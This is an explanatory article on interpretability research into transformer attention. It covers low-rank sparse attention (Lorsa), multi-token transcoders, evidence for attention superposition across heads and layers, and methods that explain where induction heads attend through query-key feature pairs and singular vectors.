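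An understandable Lorsa head may still perform only part of a task. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama-3.1-8B together retrieve 36. One responds to first numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

Lorsa reconstructs the layer's output less accurately than an SAE. This is expected, because the SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to predict it from the layer's input. The two methods' errors are correlated in size and direction, so some part of the attention output seems hard for either to represent, perhaps because it is rare, dense or non-linear.

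### Multi-token transcoders

Anthropic researchers first tried something similar to Lorsa. Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many heads to imitate an attention layer, and penalised each head by

$$\big(\|W_{QK}\|_*\; \|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. They wanted a penalty that separates unrelated rules but keeps induction together. Suppose a model has ten unrelated rules, each with one singular value of 1 in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. With $\beta = 0.75$, ten separate heads cost 10, while one combined head costs $(10 \times 10)^{0.75} \approx 32$. For an induction head with ten such values in each circuit, splitting the OV circuit over ten heads would mean repeating the whole QK circuit ten times. That would cost $10 \times 10^{0.75} \approx 56$, so a single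 head is cheaper.

This penalty would have avoided splitting copying into thousands of features, as SAEs and Lorsa both do. Some of the trained heads appeared to perform induction, but the results were messy and the researchers could not solve the problems with training. They still think the approach could work.

They turned to multi-token transcoders, which don't learn attention patterns. Each feature has three parts. An encoder computes an activation $g_i(x_s)$ at every source token, much as in an SAE. A list of weights $\alpha_{ih}$ combines the original heads' attention patterns into one pattern for the feature. A decoder direction $d_i$ writes the result at the destination:

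$$\hat y_t = \sum_i d_i \sum_{s \le t} \Big(\alpha_{i0}\,[s = t] + \sum_h \alpha_{ih}\, A^h_{ts}\Big)\, g_i(x_s)$$

The term with $\alpha_{i0}$ lets a feature stay at the same token, so the transcoder can also imitate an MLP. The training loss adds two penalties to the squared error, one on the encoder activations and one that prevents dead features.

Suppose such a dictionary existed for GPT-2 Small and contained an induction feature for the hyphen, with a weight of 0.5 on each of Heads 5.1 and 5.5. The feature's activation at the earlier hyphen is 4. After a one-token match, Head 5.1 gives the hyphen 0.3 of its attention and Head 5.5 gives it 0.7, so the feature arrives with a strength of $4 \times (0.15 + 0.35) = 2.0$. After a longer match, the heads give it 0.7 and 0.9, and the strength rises to 3.2. Each head's contribution therefore changes with the text even though the feature's weights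 are fixed.

In the 18-layer model the researchers studied, induction features formed the clusters described earlier and relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction. A separate cluster seemed to handle induction in code. Other features used negative weights, and many of these attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single softmax can do. The researchers don't know what these features do, but compare them to edge detectors in image processing.

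### The cost of allowing only one head

To test whether features need several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature can use only the head where it has the largest weight. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often moved information between apparently unrelated tokens. They called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

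The experiment gives good evidence that the best features combine several attention patterns, but redundancy could produce the same result. In the hyphen example, a dictionary limited to one head per feature would need one copy of the feature for Head 5.1 and another for Head 5.5. If each copy had a source activation of 2, together they would give the same 2.0 and 3.2 as before. L0 would double, even though both heads recognisably perform induction for the hyphen. Features that use the difference between two patterns would also need at least two copies.

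Lorsa's distribution implies a similar amount of sharing. If each head in the last group needs four original heads, the average Lorsa head needs about 1.9, or more if some need more than four. The two results come from different models and methods, so the agreement is only rough. Lorsa's figure also gives rarely and frequently active heads equal weight, whereas L0 counts a feature each time it is active.

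Some researchers still prefer to encode each head separately. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a dictionary for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The dictionary has a separate encoder for each head and a shared decoder, with the stated aim of preventing features from entangling several heads during training. Separate encoders make each feature easy to assign to a head, but the Anthropic result suggests that they could also require more active features.

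### Sharing between layers

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features that span two layers. They trained SAEs on the heads' value vectors, before attention moves information between tokens. One SAE was trained on layer 4, another on layer 10, and a third on both. These two layers have the model's clearest induction heads.

The joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined to reach the same normalised error. With the same number of active features (L0), its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. The researchers took this as significant evidence that attention features span layers.

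The result shows that the two layers' values contain much of the same information, but the layers may not be performing one computation together. The residual stream carries information forward, so if the identity of "Potter" was available in layer 4, it may still be available in layer 10, and induction heads in both layers would read it. If two separate SAEs each needed 20 features to describe the same information about a token, a joint SAE could describe both layers with 20 features instead of 40. Complete overlap would therefore produce the observed halving even if each layer's heads worked alone. The value vectors also contain no information about where each head sends what it reads.

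The size of the advantage may depend on how the researchers combined the errors. They added the normalised errors of the separate SAEs and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If normalised error means the fraction of variance left unexplained, and the layers have equal variance, the correct divisor is 2, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ would overstate the separate SAEs' error by 41%. With another normalisation, $\sqrt{2}$ could be correct.

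### Significant evidence, but no confirmed example

The 2025 update reported "significant evidence" of attention superposition across both heads and layers. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that update, still suspected it exists but had no confirmed example in a real language model.

The two views are compatible because they use different standards. The 2025 update used "superposition" for any feature spread across heads and measured an average over a whole dictionary. Such an average can make it likely that some features are in superposition without identifying one. The 2026 paper requires a specific behaviour that becomes clear only across several heads, or one hidden in their weak activations, like the Hebrew feature that earlier work found in an MLP layer.

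The later position fits the evidence better, since the single-head comparison and the value SAEs both have simpler explanations. Luger and colleagues also doubt whether existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that happens in real heads. They would like to see a real example first and then a toy model that reproduces it.

Induction is probably a poor place to look for one, since the heads that share its features usually each perform induction on their own. One eighth of Lorsa heads draw on more than three original heads, and these would be a better starting point for the removal tests described earlier.

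An analysis of MLP layers gives another reason to ask for specific examples. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features of MLP transcoders are single neurons. The other features did not help explain the model's local behaviour and were less likely to reappear in a transcoder retrained with a different random seed. If this also happens in attention layers, some features that combine several heads may be artifacts of dictionary training. Retraining a Lorsa layer or a multi-token transcoder with several seeds would show whether multi-head features reappear as reliably as single-head ones.

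### Previous-token attention across several heads

A day after Luger and colleagues published their paper, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere described attention behaviours that do span heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. Like Cao and colleagues, they split each weight matrix into components that each read from one direction and write to one direction. Training favours sets of components where only a few are needed on any token and the rest can be removed in any combination. A component of the query matrix can write to the queries of all six heads at once.

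The clearest case is previous-token attention, which induction heads depend on. Head 1.1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in the layer give it a smaller share. In several heads, the layer's largest query component and largest key component interact most strongly at short distances. This query component was the only one tested whose removal caused a large drop in attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

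This is strong evidence that the heads share a rule for where to attend. However, the parts of the residual stream that they read from overlap about as much as random subspaces would, or less. The heads therefore seem to use the same rule but each seem to move different information.

It doesn't meet Anthropic's standard, because Head 1.1 is easy to recognise as a previous-token head on its own. The method may also have merged similar behaviours. The two components are necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so combining what several heads do on almost every token reduces the number of components with little downside. Merging requires the heads to respond to the same direction, but redundant heads could do that too.

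In a second behaviour, the same query component interacts with a key component for punctuation, line breaks and brackets, which affects almost every head in the layer. Heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to these tokens a short distance back, while Head 1.4 attends to them much further back. One can describe most of these heads separately, though the role of Head 1.3 is less clear. The October 2026 version of the paper repeats the claim that attention components usually span several heads.

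No comparable result exists for induction. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied an earlier form of weight decomposition to a two-layer model trained on an induction task, but each layer had only one head, so the model can't show how induction is split across heads.

### Complete replacement models

Lorsa has since become part of a larger system. Researchers commonly trace circuits by replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. This method keeps the attention patterns frozen, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the resulting graphs therefore can't explain where the model attends.

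OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team that developed Lorsa, combined Lorsa layers with MLP transcoders and called the result a complete replacement model. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. Each layer has about 16,000 Lorsa heads, of which 64 are active on a token, according to Neuronpedia. In Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each Lorsa head in a graph comes with the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention.

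This goes beyond the first Lorsa paper, in which the researchers trained Lorsa and transcoders on a two-layer transformer and obtained a clear graph of the induction circuit. In larger models, their early attempts to find Lorsa heads that influence one another through queries or keys failed. The Qwen3-1.7B release makes such heads easier to look for, but the announcement doesn't include measurements of induction or of how Lorsa heads divide among the original heads. Pythia-160M remains the best-documented case for both.

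### When an output SAE is enough

The newer dictionaries provide more information about each feature but are harder to train:

| | Attention-output SAE | Multi-token transcoder | Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Attention output at one token | Layer input for a whole text | Layer input for a whole text |
| Attention patterns | Already applied | Mixtures of the original patterns | Newly learned |
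| Link between features and heads | Varies with the text | Fixed weights for each feature | Estimated after training |
| Activations available at | Destination | Source and destination | Source and destination |

Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multi-token transcoders, because an SAE feature has no fixed assignment to heads and no activation at the source token. But they acknowledge that output SAEs are more convenient, since these can be trained on one token position at a time. Adding output SAEs to their circuit graphs let them locate attention steps in particular layers and positions, but this helped less than they expected, because the SAE features often resembled those already in the graph or were easy to guess from it.

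An output SAE is still the practical choice for finding what a layer writes at a token and whether the prediction depends on it. The experiments on "board" and on names before or after "and" needed little more than this information. Such experiments replace the layer's output with a reconstruction, so an SAE's lower error is an advantage over Lorsa. SAEs also already exist for the Gemma and Llama models.

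Lorsa or a multi-token transcoder is worth the extra work for studying what attention heads read from source tokens, for example whether two induction heads read the same information from "Potter". Trained Lorsa layers are already available for Pythia-160M, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, so researchers don't have to train their own for those models.

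## Explaining where an induction head attends

An attention-output feature identifies what a layer wrote, but not why a head attended to a particular source token. In induction, the matching determines where the head attends, so the feature doesn't show what was matched. For example, the "board" feature can show that Head 1.6 copied "board", but the copy would look the same whether the head had matched one token, two tokens or a rhyme. Kissane and colleagues list the QK circuits among the parts of the transformer they left unexplained. Jermyn and colleagues called the formation of attention patterns the core remaining problem in understanding attention.

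### From one score to a sum over feature pairs

Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position $t$ to an earlier position $s$ is

$$e_{ts} = x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s$$

leaving out LayerNorm and a constant divisor. A residual-stream SAE expresses each of the two vectors as active features, a constant vector and an error, $x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$. Substituting this on both sides and multiplying out gives

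$$e_{ts} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_s)\; d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the current token (the query side) with one at the source token (the key side), and is zero unless both are active. With invented numbers, suppose "current token is Harry" has an activation of 4 at the second "Harry", "previous token is Harry" has an activation of 3 at "Potter", and the weights between them come to 0.5. This pair then adds $4 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 6$ to the score.

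A score of 6 means little by itself, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If every token scored 6, the head would spread its attention evenly. A token that scores 3 less than "Potter" gets about 5% ($e^{-3}$) as much attention. To explain the attention pattern, a feature pair therefore has to raise the score of one token above the others. Terms that combine a query feature with the key side's constant vector are the same for every source token, apart from LayerNorm's scaling, so they cancel out. Terms that combine the query side's constant vector with a key feature differ between source tokens, so they give the head a standing bias toward certain tokens.

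If 50 features are active at each token, a single attention score has 2,500 feature pairs. In models with rotary position encoding, the matrix between the features changes with the distance between the tokens.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge et al., 2024) interpreted attention through SAE features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the method and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, including two cases of induction.

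### Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary Sue

The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the standard mechanism, a query for "Aunt" would match a key for "previous token is Aunt". But Kamath and colleagues found that the heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle.

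To test this, they chose the heads that moved the most information between the two tokens, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They then scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of those heads. They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts, which is good evidence that the features direct attention on this prompt. They had to change many heads, probably because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending to "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many changes.

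They also examined the earlier step, in which attention heads add to the "Sally" position the information that "Aunt" came before it. These heads matched "first name" features in the query with "title before a name" features in the key. A standard previous-token head attends to the preceding position, whatever the tokens are. Position probably matters here too, but the researchers left it out of this analysis.

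In the second prompt, the model has to complete "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", after "Aunt Mary Sue" appeared earlier. Two feature pairs contributed independently:

| Query side, at the second "Mary" | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Strong | Weak |
| Name of aunt or uncle | Weak | Strong |

A one-dimensional query and key could not produce this table, because each cell would be the product of one number for its row and one for its column. If both diagonal cells were strong, the other two could not both be weak. The head therefore needs at least two dimensions for this one match.

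The example also resembles long-prefix induction, since the second pair indirectly indicates that "Aunt" came before "Mary". Each pair adds to the score separately, as each matching token does in the circuit D'Angelo and colleagues worked out. Nobody has reported the same analysis for Head 5.1.

### From "gleam" to the line after "dream"

In 2026, Luger and colleagues applied the method to the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". They split both the attention score and the head's output into features, and the strongest ones have the same structure as literal induction:

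| | Literal induction | The "gleam" head |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Current token is X | "ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key | Token after X | Line break after an "ee" sound |
| Value | Current token is Y | Current token is a line break |
| Output | Say Y | Say a line break |

Only the matching differs. Copying the line break is useful in a rhyming poem because a word that rhymes with the end of an earlier line probably ends a line too. An output SAE would probably show only that the head predicted a line break by induction. Discovering the rhyme requires the features on the QK side.

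The same head also performs ordinary induction, for example on repeated instances of "I'm". Luger and colleagues found other heads that match opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", words across languages, or the first items of two lists.

The feature pairs for one example may not give a rule that holds for others. For the head that links the two parts of a year, the pairs were "current token is 1" and the three-digit ending, which suggests that the head works for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed this limit, so the "gleam" explanation may also have exceptions that one example can't show.

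After finding a feature pair, one can also ask how the key feature reached the source token. Luger and colleagues traced this for a different head, which attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" in a text about Zambia. The strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. They then found an earlier head that attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote the Zambia features to "a". A previous-token head prepares an induction head's keys in the same way, so this procedure could trace an induction match back to its origin.

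### Eight feature pairs in GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues tried the method once, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They studied the attention of the name mover Head 9.9 from the final "to" to the second name. This head isn't an induction head, but its query contains information from the induction heads in layer 5, which Head 8.6 copies to the final token. For this path, the score is

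$$x_{\text{resid}}^\top\, \big(W_K^{9.9}\big)^\top W_Q^{9.9}\; W_O^{8.6} W_V^{8.6}\; x_{\text{attn}}$$

where $x_{\text{attn}}$ is the output of layer 5 at the repeated name and $x_{\text{resid}}$ is the residual stream at the second name. The researchers split the first into attention-output features and the second into residual-stream features.

Four features stood out on the query side, all of them "and" features for repeated names. Two stood out on the key side, both active on names that follow "and". The eight pairs they form explained 62% of the variance in the attention scores over 100 prompts. All the terms with a reconstruction error on either side explained only about 15%.

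The pairs had opposite effects in the two types of prompt. In "When John and Mary went", where "John" is repeated, they raised the score of the second name, "Mary", which is the right answer. In "When Mary and John went", they lowered the score of the second name, "John". The S-inhibition head 8.6 therefore also steers attention towards the right name in the first type of prompt.

The 62% is limited evidence that the features explain the attention scores. If it was measured across both types of prompt, much of the variance may come from the difference between the types, and the query features are the ones that distinguish them. Explaining why scores vary within one type would be a harder test. The figure also covers only the path through Head 8.6, not the whole score of Head 9.9, and it doesn't explain why the induction heads in layer 5 attended to their own source tokens.

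### Learning query and key features directly

A residual-stream SAE contains many features that a given head does not use. Training an SAE on the head's own queries and keys avoids this. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* describes a two-week project that trained separate SAEs on the queries and keys of several heads.

In a two-layer model without MLPs, the features of induction Head 1.6 matched the standard mechanism. Query features usually meant "I am X" and key features "I follow X", where X was a common token or a group of related ones. On the test prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", the model gave the correct continuation, "urs", a probability of 0.89. Replacing the head's queries and keys with their SAE reconstructions changed this only to 0.88. Removing the single key feature "I follow D" reduced the probability to 0.008, while keeping only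 that key feature left it at 0.78, although around 100 features were active at a time. L0, the number of active features, can therefore greatly overstate how many matter for a particular match.

The results were worse for Head 5.1 of GPT-2 Small. The original head gave "urs" 0.63 of its attention on this prompt, but the reconstruction gave it only 0.13. The original figure is surprisingly high for a long-prefix head, because only "D" matches exactly. "Mrs" comes before the first "D" and "Mr" before the second, so the two may count as a partial match. If so, the SAEs may have lost the information about the preceding token. The SAEs may also have been poor, since the author had trouble training good ones for this model. The project found no clear difference between GPT-2 Small's induction heads.

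Separate dictionaries still leave every query feature free to interact with every key feature. Jermyn and colleagues tried to remove this complication in 2025 by learning the features in pairs, a method they call QK diagonalization. Query feature $i$ interacts only with key feature $i$:

$$\hat e_{ts} = \sum_i g_i(q_t)\, h_i(k_s)$$

Here $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the activations that two learned encoders compute from the head's query and key. A softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern. Training reduces the difference between this pattern and the original one while penalising the number of active features.

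Such a decomposition is useful only if few pairs are active at once. The score of a head with 64 dimensions is already a sum of 64 products, one for each entry of the query and key, so a dictionary that needs 64 active pairs is no simpler. The researchers wanted far fewer active pairs, with a normalised error of no more than about 0.25, and struggled to achieve both with one-dimensional pairs.

In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the attention scores, and adding more features did not help. When the researchers trained on one head at a time, the other features were mostly dead. When they trained on all the heads in a layer together, the other features tended to cancel out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them. The induction features were usually easy to interpret, and many matched more than identical tokens. Some matched surnames,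 some matched words for directions, and some matched syllables in words beginning with C or K.

The researchers suspected that a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs can't represent how attention patterns form, though they could not rule out a training problem. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* supports this suspicion, since Lorsa also lost accuracy with smaller queries and keys. The "Aunt Mary" case gives a concrete reason for it, since that case needs at least two dimensions. Two different training methods ran into the same difficulty, but this evidence doesn't prove that one-dimensional pairs must fail.

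Jermyn and colleagues therefore turned to pairs with several dimensions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) also allow more than one dimension in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They split the space that queries and keys share into small subspaces. In language models, they found interpretable subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding (keeping track of which items belong together).

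### Rules for when a feature is active

The explanations so far concern particular texts, but Friedman and colleagues extracted general rules from their per-head SAEs. For each output feature, they took the 100 most promising key features and, for each of those, the 100 best query features, then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. Each pair gives a skip-gram rule, like the one for "If" and "then".

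The test of the rules covered 100 features per head, using texts where each feature was either most active or completely inactive. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but the rules fitted worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it left out weak activations, where features are usually least specific.

Absence rules and counting rules also reflect the competition for attention. An absence rule describes a distractor, a token that draws attention away from the key and suppresses the output feature. For example, one feature was active at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" had occurred. At different points, the paper reports distractors for over a quarter, over a third and a majority of the features. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and inserting more copies of the distractor lowered the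 feature's activation further. Many misses for the "board" feature have a similar cause. Counting rules describe features that depend on how often a token has occurred, such as one in Head 0.10 that was more active after several instances of "games".

This method suits induction poorly because it assumes that one key feature both attracts attention and supplies the copied information. In an induction head, the feature "previous token is Harry" attracts attention, while the feature "current token is Potter" supplies the information. The researchers acknowledge that the two features can differ. Even with separate features for each role, a list of rules would need one entry for every token that might come before "Potter", whereas the head applies one general rule to all of them.

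### Reading the match from the weights

The factor $d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j$ doesn't depend on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed it for SAE features and the attention heads in the next layer of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They then applied a softmax over the whole dictionary, as if every feature were a token the head could attend to. They called a feature a query specialist if at least one head put over 95% of its attention for that query on ten key features. They called it a key hub if its ten strongest queries put more than 25% of their attention on it on average.

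To check these labels, they removed each feature on the text where it was most active and measured the change in attention. They then compared this change with the effect of removing another feature of similar size at the same position. The median ratio of the first effect to the second ranged from 43 to 2,161 for query specialists and from 9 to 37 for key hubs, depending on the model and layer. The weights therefore identify features that affect attention. The largest ratios may partly reflect comparison features that had almost no effect on the head, so they don't show that the changes in attention were large.

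Liu and Deng did not study induction specifically, but their calculation could help explain Heads 5.1 and 5.5. If Head 5.1 matches two tokens, it should have strong pairs in which the query feature concerns the previous token and the key feature concerns the token two places back. These pairs should be weaker in Head 5.5.

The weights can also be split without any SAE. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ as a sum of one-dimensional pairs, with perpendicular directions $u_k$ on the query side and $v_k$ on the key side:

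$$e_{ts} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_t^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when these directions correspond to features. In a toy model with known features, the directions aligned closely with the features that the head had to match. The features of real models aren't known, so the researchers tested whether only a few directions account for the attention to any one token, as should happen if the directions are features.

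They subtracted the average score of the other tokens, because tokens compete for attention, and counted how many terms were needed to reach the remaining score. One to four terms were usually enough for heads in Pythia-160M that take part in the name-completion task. The counts were also small for most of the heads they examined in GPT-2, over 128 prompts. When they randomly rotated the directions in Pythia, the score was no longer concentrated in a few terms, so the concentration isn't just a result of the matrix having a few large singular values.

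The count can be too low when terms cancel. If the contributions are 5, 4, −2 and −4, the total is 3. The first term alone exceeds that total, although all four affect the score. The rotation test used a different measure that doesn't have this problem.

The greater difficulty for induction heads is that the decomposition has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors, while a head that performs induction on random tokens has to match thousands of different tokens. When Franco and colleagues gave their toy head more features than it had dimensions, most singular vectors still aligned with features, but some features had to share directions. The singular vectors of a real induction head may therefore represent groups or mixtures of tokens, so a pair that helps match "Harry" may not represent "Harry" alone.
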